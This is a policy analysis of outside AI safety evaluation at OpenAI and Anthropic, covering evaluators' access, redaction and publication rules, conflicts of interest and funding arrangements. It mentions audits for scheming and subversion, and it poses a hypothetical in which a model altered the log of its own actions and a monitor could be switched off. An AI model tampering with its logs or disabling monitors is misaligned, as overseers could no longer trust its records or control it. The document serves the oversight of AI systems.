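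Suppose Apollo read 10,000 random transcripts of internal use and found no attempt at subversion. The true rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000. If there were 100 million transcripts in total, they could still contain up to 30,000 attempts. To rule out even one attempt, Apollo would need to search nearly all the transcripts, probably with software, and trust the software to recognize an attempt.

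The calculation also assumes that Apollo drew its sample from all the transcripts. If OpenAI supplied transcripts from only one team, the result would apply only to that team. Likewise, an evaluator that studied every record from one of four training stages would learn nothing directly about the other three. A small random sample of all the records can therefore be more useful than complete access to one part of them.

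Under international auditing standards, a financial auditor whose client withholds evidence must ask the client's managers to lift the restriction and, if they refuse, must generally tell the board. If the missing evidence could conceal errors that are both large and widespread, the auditor must resign or, where that isn't practical, publish a disclaimer of opinion. This is a statement that the auditor could not reach a view on the accounts, and investors take it as a serious warning.

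AI evaluators have no such convention, and a reader may take "we found no subversion" to mean that there was none. Apollo plans to list the questions it was unable to assess. It could also rate each of its four claims as supported, refuted or impossible to judge with the access it had. A company that wanted a "supported" verdict would then have a reason to provide more evidence.

### Altman's pledge and the program

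The restrictions look severe compared with the "employee-like access" Altman pledged. Nobody has defined that phrase, and OpenAI could fairly point out that few employees of a large company can see everything, but even a junior employee can normally message a colleague without asking permission. The AI Evaluator Forum avoided the ambiguity in its letter by asking for the access that highly privileged employees have.

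Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what the evaluators have missed. Korbak, the former OpenAI researcher, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

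Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, replied to such criticism that evaluators would have deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", chosen because they matter most for assessing important safety claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, pointed to the closer relationships the company expects to develop.

Ahmad and Von Arx may both be right, since an evaluator can have deep access to a few things and none to the rest. The weakness in Ahmad's reply is that OpenAI decides which tools and models matter most. An evaluator working from a prepared selection is much less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody thought to show them.

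OpenAI has a reason to start cautiously. Unreleased checkpoints are among its most valuable secrets, and each additional person who can reach them adds some risk of a leak. METR also works inside Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so OpenAI has to trust METR to keep each company's secrets from the other. These concerns would justify introducing employee-like access in steps, with a date for each, but OpenAI has published no such timetable. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out an assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, which would be a step in that direction, but they have not finalized the details.

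### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo Research knowingly accepted less access than it wanted. In late September, it argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access".

Apollo had a large say in what it would investigate. The four claims that OpenAI assigned it closely follow a list in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October. The paper argues that a developer must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. But OpenAI kept control of the evidence, and the two organisations soon quarrelled over it.

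In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained on social media that OpenAI took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision during the talks.

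Chen and Meinke may both be partly right. OpenAI had always planned the assessment in two stages, so it may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. But Meinke was describing what OpenAI regarded as the full scope, and OpenAI's announcement had promised several kinds of material even for the first stage, including unreleased models, evaluation results and behavior flagged by monitors. In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen did not say how much access OpenAI intended to give or when. He did confirm that the two sides were still negotiating access, more than two weeks after OpenAI announced the program.

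If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't do the job OpenAI announced. Records from one part of training could help Apollo judge whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, which happens outside training. Nightingale also wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had promised in its announcement. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but that doesn't address the complaint about scope.

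Apollo's public complaint, which drew a rebuke from one of OpenAI's most senior researchers, also shows that a fee from the company doesn't always keep an evaluator quiet. The dispute doesn't show how Apollo would report a damaging finding, or that paid evaluators are bolder than unpaid ones. Transluce, which takes no payment, said before its pilot began that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

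Apollo also has some power over OpenAI. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight of AI, saying the government lacks the expertise, and has offered outside organizations like Apollo as an alternative. If Apollo left and explained why, OpenAI would find that argument harder to make. When an auditor resigns from an American public company, the company must report it within four business days and ask the auditor for a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. No such rule covers AI evaluators, though Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work might let it give a similar public account.

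If OpenAI resolves the dispute by widening Apollo's access, the other evaluators will learn that complaining can work. If it ends the pilot early or never invites Apollo back, they will have a reason to keep their own complaints private.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving an evaluator access. When it began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026, Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. This is a useful way to measure access because it starts from what the company knows rather than what it is willing to share.

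According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, although it can require some redactions. The risk assessment team is a good comparison because its members need to see a wide range of evidence to do their work, whereas an employee in sales might not be able to see a training run.

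On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August risk report and extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

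METR included the remark about the threshold even though it depends on Anthropic for its most privileged access to any AI company. An evaluator desperate to keep its access could easily have left the remark out. Wide access also strengthened the remark, because with only the public report, METR could have questioned Anthropic's reasoning but would have had much less evidence about how quickly the company's research was accelerating.

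Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. METR disclosed in the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so the report's conclusions rest partly on judgments that readers have to take on trust. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report even with them. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

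An evaluator's independence matters more as its access widens. Skeptics can repeat an analysis of public material, but if the evaluator used material that even a parliamentary committee can't see, they can only ask whether it had a reason to be lenient.

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got employee-like access there, and in March 2026 it spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI might say that it will also expand METR's access gradually, but its history with METR is about as long as Anthropic's, so unfamiliarity can't explain why it limited METR to one training run. METR published its review of the gpt-oss experiments in October 2025, five days before its review of an Anthropic pilot report on the risk of sabotage by models. OpenAI has since let METR test a model before release, investigate the Hugging Face breach and look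 for gaps in its monitoring.

### Fear of losing access

METR's criticism of Anthropic and its earlier report on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring show that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish bad news about it. But if METR had softened a different finding to protect its access, outsiders would have seen only the milder report and would not have known that a harsher one was possible.

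Narrow access is much easier to detect than findings softened for fear of losing access. Transluce's list of refused requests will show readers where it could not look, and Apollo could complain about its scope because it knew what OpenAI had promised. An evaluator that softens a finding has no reason to disclose it, and its researchers may not fully realize they are doing it. Apollo and Transluce both have a right to describe the conditions of their work, which does a lot to address narrow access but little to address the fear of losing it.

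Wider access can make evaluators more afraid of losing it. An evaluator that sees a handful of models for six weeks loses little if the company ends its access, but one that has used internal tools for a year on almost the same terms as the company's own staff may have built its whole research program around them. Critics who ask OpenAI for employee-like access are right that evaluators need it, but granting it would also give OpenAI something more valuable to take away later.

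A contract could limit this danger by restricting the company's grounds for ending access during an assessment. It could allow OpenAI to remove an evaluator for a security breach or for disclosing secrets, but not for an unwelcome finding, and could require the company to give its reasons in writing. It is not public whether the current contracts contain such a clause. The evaluator would also need to be able to publish OpenAI's reasons, because a company that wants to remove an evaluator can usually find a security concern to cite.

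### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees, whom the company can fire. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The accusations against them included sharing confidential information with METR. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also took part in the investigation and was a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

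Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side a week later in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond what their jobs required. They write that nobody had handled an investigation like the Hugging Face one before and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time and considered close contact with the investigators essential to building trust.

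The letter also answers other allegations. Balesni had been working with people at several companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he had senior support, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes and had already asked for the access to end. All three deny leaking information for an article in The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

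Their letter is an account by people defending their reputations, and outsiders can't establish the facts from it. If they passed on confidential material without permission, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. A company that lets outsiders investigate it needs to control who tells them what, particularly when the material could help a rival or an attacker. If the rules were unclear, though, firing people for misjudging them was harsh.

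For evaluators, the remaining staff's beliefs about the firings may matter more than which side is right. Korbak and colleagues write that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak and that employees no longer know what is permitted. There is no independent measure of this fear. But an employee who knows that METR's main contact lost his job, and is unsure which of his conversations led to it, may become more careful even if she doesn't believe OpenAI acted unfairly.

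OpenAI's list of employees approved to talk to Apollo could help the people on it, because they can later point to the company's permission, which is safer than relying on an informal norm. Other employees may take the list as confirmation that talking is risky. OpenAI must also formally confirm an informal disclosure before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish the same fact independently. An employee who reveals a problem may therefore expect her managers to ask where the information came from.

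The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify dropping METR or giving evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept METR and named it as an embedded assessor in November. It gave evaluators less than Altman had pledged, but nothing public shows that the firings were the reason, and by 22 September OpenAI had already described its plans more vaguely than Altman had.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules would remove much of the guesswork, but an employee might still not want her manager to know that she had raised a concern. In accounting, American law requires the audit committee of a listed company to have a procedure through which employees can report doubts about the accounts confidentially and anonymously. OpenAI could create a similar route to its embedded evaluators by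 exempting safety concerns from the rule that Apollo must involve the company first. Apollo could then look for evidence in the records it is allowed to see, without revealing who raised the concern.

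## Publication rights, disclosure of conflicts and appeals

OpenAI promises evaluators independence in publishing their assessments but keeps several powers over what the public sees. An evaluator that finds a problem inside OpenAI must satisfy the company's confidentiality rules before publishing the finding. OpenAI set general rules for all four evaluators in its announcement of 16 November, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* reproduces. Apollo and Transluce have also described their own terms.

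### From discovery to publication

Suppose Apollo's researchers find 14 internal sessions in which a model altered the log of its own actions, and an engineer then tells them that staff noticed the same behavior in March. Apollo can put the sessions directly into its draft report, but not the engineer's remark, because conversations with employees are off the record.

OpenAI says this rule encourages candor and protects employees' privacy. Apollo can still use the remark to decide where to look. If Apollo finds a March bug report describing the altered logs, it has established the fact independently and can publish it. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI can confirm, correct or clarify the statement without naming the engineer, or it can decline. OpenAI cited this process in its reply to NPR when critics complained about the limits on talking to staff.

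Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. How much readers can infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI agrees to such requests. If the company readily confirms harmless facts, a refusal suggests that the fact was secret, embarrassing or false. American intelligence agencies avoid giving such hints by refusing to confirm or deny some matters even when they have nothing to hide. OpenAI could make its refusals similarly uninformative by declining most requests. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing how many attestations they requested and received.

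It is also unclear whether Apollo could print the exact statement that OpenAI declined to confirm. "OpenAI would not confirm that staff knew about the altered logs in March" is far more informative than "OpenAI declined one attestation", but printing it would come close to publishing the engineer's remark.

OpenAI then reviews the draft. The table compares what Apollo and Transluce have said publicly about this stage.

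| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Stated limit on redactions | Not simply because a finding is unfavorable | None described |
| What the evaluator may say about them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
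| Results from unreleased models | No ban described | No results from internal-only models |

Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove nearly any piece of evidence. Both evaluators describe OpenAI as having a right to request redactions, which suggests they could refuse. In its general rules, OpenAI goes further and says it retains "the right to redact confidential information". Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator that refused a redaction could publish anyway or would have to wait for a ruling.

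Apollo's protection for unfavorable findings, which Mowshowitz quotes, is valuable but incomplete. OpenAI can't remove the 14 sessions simply because they look bad, but it could plausibly cite the confidentiality of the logs they come from. A fair test would be whether OpenAI had published the same kind of information when it was flattering. If the company's own safety documents give the number of internal sessions in which a monitor caught a model misbehaving, it would be hard to argue that Apollo's count must stay secret.

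It also matters which details OpenAI removes. Readers would lose little without the name of the monitoring tool, but without the number of sessions they would be left with a phrase such as "several sessions", which could mean 3 or 300.

OpenAI may also ask evaluators to delay publication while it fixes a security or safety problem, as it had said it would in the September principles that Constantin reported. Delays are sometimes necessary, because if Apollo found an easy way to switch off a monitor, publishing it immediately could help someone exploit it. But OpenAI's November rules set no maximum delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes even if the company hasn't fixed it. A fault in a model's training might take longer to repair, but a deadline would still prevent an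 indefinite delay.

These terms still improve on an earlier arrangement. METR disclosed in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A company with a right of approval can block a whole report rather than only redact confidential information from it. OpenAI let METR publish, and its new general rules mention redactions and delays but not approval.

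### Findings about internal-only models

Transluce's agreement is stricter. It prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses, whether or not the results reveal particular secrets. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but its public report will cover only assessments of released models.

Suppose Transluce checks how well one of OpenAI's evaluations detects deception in five models. The evaluation catches 90% of deceptive answers from each of four released models but only 40% from a newer, internal one. Transluce could publish the four scores of 90%. Even the 80% average across all five would hide the most important result, that the evaluation may be failing on newer models.

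OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, because competitors could use results about an unreleased model to learn how capable it is and when to expect it. But OpenAI could protect that information without banning all results. For example, Transluce could report that an evaluation worked much worse on one unreleased model without naming the model or describing its abilities. Embedded evaluation is supposed to catch problems before release, so withholding every pre-release result removes much of the evaluation's value to the public.

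Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. That might let it warn readers that its published results are incomplete, but a more specific warning could count as a result about an internal model. It is also unclear whether Transluce could publish the missing results once OpenAI released the model.

### Meta-transparency in practice

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can still hide some evidence, but this right makes it hard to hide that it did so. If OpenAI removed the count of altered logs, Apollo could write that it based its conclusion on a figure it couldn't publish, and that readers therefore couldn't judge how common the behavior was.

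Apollo was the first to use the right, in December, when it complained publicly about the scope of its assessment. In the remarks that Faisal quotes, Mark Chen of OpenAI disputed the complaint but not Apollo's right to make it. The right appears to remain in place, though Chen's rebuke shows that using it can strain the relationship.

Meta-transparency works better for limits on access than for redacted evidence. If readers learn that Apollo saw only one part of a model's training, they know which conclusions to doubt. But when OpenAI has removed the main evidence for a conclusion, disclosing the redaction only lets readers know that they must take Apollo's word for it.

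### The Safety and Security Committee as a judge

OpenAI plans to address this problem by giving the unredacted reports, including anything withheld from the public, to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Committee members and evaluators can speak to each other during an assessment, including in private.

The Committee also hears appeals. A dispute over a redaction first goes to OpenAI's executives and its internal Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI must promptly tell the Committee about it. If they don't resolve it within a set period, the Committee decides. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the Committee if the usual route isn't enough.

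OpenAI therefore rules first on disputes in which it is a party, and it has not published a time limit for that stage. If executives took two weeks to settle a dispute about evidence that Transluce needed, that would use up a third of its six-week pilot.

It is doubtful that the Committee can judge these disputes neutrally. According to the critical campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, 9 of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who became the Committee's chair in 2024, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. If the Committee has four or more members, all drawn from the Foundation's board, at least half of them would also owe duties to the company whose redactions they were reviewing.

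Even Kolter and Christiano would have some stake in the outcome, because they help to govern the Foundation, which held about 26% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. A damaging report could reduce the charity's wealth. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, so if he serves on the Committee, he might need to withdraw from a dispute between METR and OpenAI.

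However, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow the Committee to require the company to halt the release of a model. Directors must also put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues. A dispute about redactions might not count as a safety and security issue, because the Committee could treat it as a commercial question about trade secrets, where directors may weigh the company's profits.

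American company law has a similar arrangement. A listed company's audit committee, whose members come from its own board, resolves disagreements between managers and the auditor. Members may not accept consulting fees from the company or be part of its management. By that standard, the overlap between OpenAI's boards is less worrying than directors' other interests. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A director in that position gains when OpenAI grows quickly, though nobody has shown that such interests influenced a safety decision.

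The directors may also lack time. The Not For Private Gain coalition, which campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, questioned in November 2025 whether a handful of part-time directors could do the Committee's work. Judging whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a problem can take days of technical reading, and the Committee may need staff for this who don't report to OpenAI's executives.

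The Committee can act on evidence the public never sees, but it is better described as a powerful internal overseer than as a neutral judge. OpenAI could make the Committee's rulings easier to trust by publishing how many disputes reached it and how often it sided with the evaluator. An outside arbitrator could also rule on redactions, leaving the Committee to decide what OpenAI should do about the findings.

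### Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods

Evaluators have their own conflicts to disclose, but OpenAI has not yet published binding rules about them. In November it said it was working with the evaluators "to develop clear processes for both conflicts and cool-off periods". The table gives OpenAI's position on each question such rules would have to answer.

| Question | OpenAI's position in November 2026 |
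|---|---|
| Who must disclose a conflict? | Not stated |
| What must they disclose? | No list; OpenAI gives personal relationships and financial interests as examples |
| To whom? | Not stated |
| How far back must they look? | Not stated |
| How long is a cooling-off period, and whom does it cover? | Not stated |

OpenAI adds that the processes should give evaluators flexibility in how they reduce a conflict, and that decisions to ask someone to step aside should be transparent. It doesn't say whether the public would learn about those decisions. In the meantime, evaluators apply their own policies, and AEF-1 if they have adopted it. The private contracts may contain stricter rules.

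The program needs a rule on personal relationships because so many people in AI safety have worked together. According to Korbak and colleagues, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had worked on the company's alignment evaluations. Balesni is also one of Apollo's founders, so if he had stayed at OpenAI, Apollo's team might have had to judge his work. A rule could have kept his close friends off that part of the assessment without excluding all of Apollo.

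A cooling-off period can protect secrets by making an evaluator who has worked inside Anthropic wait before entering OpenAI. It can also protect independence by making an evaluator wait before taking a job at the company it assessed. OpenAI describes only the aim of protecting competitive information. American accounting law protects auditors' independence by generally barring a firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

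The same rule would be easy to adapt. If an Apollo researcher joined OpenAI in a senior safety role soon after the pilot, Apollo could have to wait a year before assessing OpenAI again. Making evaluators wait a long time between assessing rival companies is harder to justify, because few people can do this work. A six-month gap would protect each company's secrets, but it could leave the most experienced evaluators idle or confined to one company.

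### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 work at Anthropic is the best available test of whether an unfavorable finding can remain in a report after redaction. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research, and criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

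Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up too, but the criticism still became public. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall pace and the models it expected to build. The timing doesn't show that METR caused the statement. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for regulation.

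The criticism survived, but that doesn't show whether METR got the size of the acceleration right. Readers have no way to find out whether the redacted evidence pointed to a factor of three or only 1.3. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a method that speeds up research would be valuable to competitors. But the same reason would apply to almost any strong evidence about acceleration, so the public may never see the best of it.

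Under Transluce's terms at OpenAI, METR might not have been able to publish the finding, since the ban on results about internal-only models would cover evidence from unreleased ones. Apollo's terms are closer to what METR had at Anthropic. Under those terms, OpenAI could have asked to hide the evidence, but Apollo could have published its conclusion and described what was missing.

### Whether disclosure cures a conflict

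Apollo and Transluce rely heavily on disclosure. They tell readers who pays them and what limited their work, and leave readers to allow for any bias. An experiment suggests that people do this badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The students saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so an adviser who had examined it closely suggested a value to them.

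The researchers paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for accuracy too, but paid others more when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more from high guesses learned about that incentive.

| How the researchers paid advisers | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
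| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4.00 on average when estimators knew about the incentive. Estimators became more skeptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by only $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02, which was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it.

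Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced biased advice when recipients could punish the adviser. Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, those in Sunita Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) could choose whether to have a conflict. When they had to disclose any conflict, they mostly avoided having one, and their advice improved.

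Research on how expert readers respond to disclosures is mixed. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Doctors were about half as likely to be willing to prescribe a drug when the summary named industry funding as when it named public funding. They marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones, and so discounted good research too heavily. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers saw authors' conflicts of interest and others didn't. The disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings of nearly 1,500 manuscripts.

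Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, Apollo has a reputation to protect, and it is unlikely to exaggerate just because it has disclosed a fee. But its readers would have the same problem as the estimators, because knowing that OpenAI paid Apollo doesn't tell them whether "no clear evidence of subversion" should be "some evidence". Where OpenAI's redactions allow it, publishing the raw counts and the rules for classifying transcripts would help readers more than a longer statement about the fee.

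### FrontierMath and late disclosure

The disclosure of OpenAI's funding for the FrontierMath benchmark came too late. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, of which leading models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

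Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but it hadn't told them consistently and hadn't named OpenAI. Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

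The funding also gave OpenAI access to most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's 25% score in December came from a different version of the model with more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But people who had seen the December score had good reason to want to know who owned the questions.

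The embedded evaluators announced their ties to OpenAI before publishing any results, which avoided Epoch's main mistake with FrontierMath. Earlier disclosure by Epoch would have helped readers treat the o3 score with more caution, but it would have helped the mathematicians who wrote the problems even more. Some of them might have refused if they had known OpenAI was paying, but they found out only after OpenAI had their work.

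## Other ways to pay for outside evaluation

Money for outside evaluation could come from donors, a levy on the whole industry or a government instead of the company being evaluated. Alternatively, the company could keep paying under a contract that makes it harder to use its money as pressure. All four arrangements leave the evaluator dependent on somebody, and funding alone doesn't give an evaluator access to the company.

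| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who grants access | Who can end the work | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | The company, from evaluators with funding | The company | The company or the donors | Donors' interests and wealth |
| Pooled levy | All large developers, by formula | A third party | The company, unless a law compels it | The third party or the legislature | The body that assigns the work |
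| State evaluation | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The government | The company in Britain; the law in the EU | The government | Politicians |
| Company payment with safeguards | The company | The company | The company, under a contract | The company, on limited grounds | Whoever enforces the contract |

### Philanthropy

Donations can raise large sums for an evaluator such as METR. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the nonprofit, puts its 2025 budget at $8.2 million and its revenue at $13.6 million, with no source providing half or more. In 2026 METR raised $71 million in commitments, more than eight times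 its 2025 budget.

METR names many of its donors, including people from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. It also receives grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. Some of these funders have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round, and Jane Street has bought Anthropic shares.

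A donor who still holds such a stake could gain from a favorable report on Anthropic or a critical one on OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that any of these donors has tried to influence METR, and METR could survive the loss of any one of them. But the ban on METR's website, which covers donations from employees of frontier AI companies, doesn't mention investors, who can have as much at stake. METR has tightened its rules before. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

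Transluce tells donors that philanthropic money lets it design its tools openly and in the public interest. But employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave 38% of its revenue in 2025, so it still depends partly on the AI industry's wealth. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* describes similar ties across the field. It traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations in-house. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources recur among the funders of the rest, and some evaluators receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

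Whether donations could pay for evaluation at every large developer depends on how much evaluation people want. If seven developers each hosted a team of six, the size of Apollo's, and each team member cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $21 million a year, provided the companies supplied the compute. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover that for a little over three years if METR spent the money on nothing else. But Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture at least $200 million a year, and METR's commitments would cover only about four months of work on that scale at one company.

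Salaries make evaluation more expensive. Barnes explained that METR needs people who understand how companies train their models and must compete with those companies to hire them. Donors may also lose interest, or prefer research on catastrophic risks to duller checks on whether a company followed its own procedures. If donors' wealth is in AI shares, a fall in the market could reduce donations to every evaluator at once.

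### A pooled levy

Under a levy, every large developer would pay into a common fund, and a third party would use the fund to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. The best-known levy of this kind supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies.

Each year the PCAOB draws up a budget, about $400 million for 2025, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must approve it. Brokers and dealers pay a small part of the cost. Public companies pay most of it, in proportion to their value on the stock market:

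company's fee = total fee × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all companies that pay)

If public companies owe $350 million in total, a company with 2% of their combined value pays $7 million. Most companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing. An auditor generally may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue, so a company that refused to pay would soon have to explain to investors why it had no clean opinion.

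A public company therefore can't punish the PCAOB for a harsh inspection by withholding money. But the levy pays for inspecting auditors, and every public company still pays for its own audit, by a firm that its audit committee chose. If the same system were copied exactly for AI, OpenAI would still pay Apollo, and a levy would pay someone else to check Apollo's work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Its standards would need government approval. Such a body would make it easier to catch an evaluator that read transcripts too generously, but it wouldn't change who chooses the evaluator.

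Assigning evaluators centrally is a bigger step. The Gujarat trial combined it with central payment, and reports became much more honest. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned a rating agency to each new structured bond (one backed by a pool of loans). The final law left the decision to the SEC, which studied the idea but never adopted it.

An AI levy would also need a different formula. Google's market value depends heavily on search and advertising, so a fee based on it would have little to do with the risk from Google's models. Spending on computing power for training would be a better basis, though somebody would have to check the figures. If the levy raised $150 million in total, a developer responsible for 40% of all training spending would pay $60 million.

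That concentration is a weakness because the handful of companies providing nearly all the money for AI evaluation could easily lobby together to reduce it, whereas thousands of companies share the PCAOB's costs. Even the PCAOB came under political threat in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, although the Senate removed the provision. A levy also doesn't stop companies from tempting the staff with jobs. A PCAOB inspector who left for the audit firm KPMG brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect, and a former colleague who wanted a job there later leaked more.

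A fund could pay for more evaluators than currently exist. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI for nonprofits and government institutes. If only three organizations can examine a reinforcement learning run, assigning them at random won't make much difference. Rotating new teams through a company also exposes more of its secrets. The fund would also need a law, or a binding agreement among developers, to get its evaluators inside the companies.

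Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly expand the field. They also suggest that insurers could pay for evaluations, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. This incentive works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because an insurer that has capped its liability at $500 million loses the same amount whether a model causes $500 million or $50 billion of damage.

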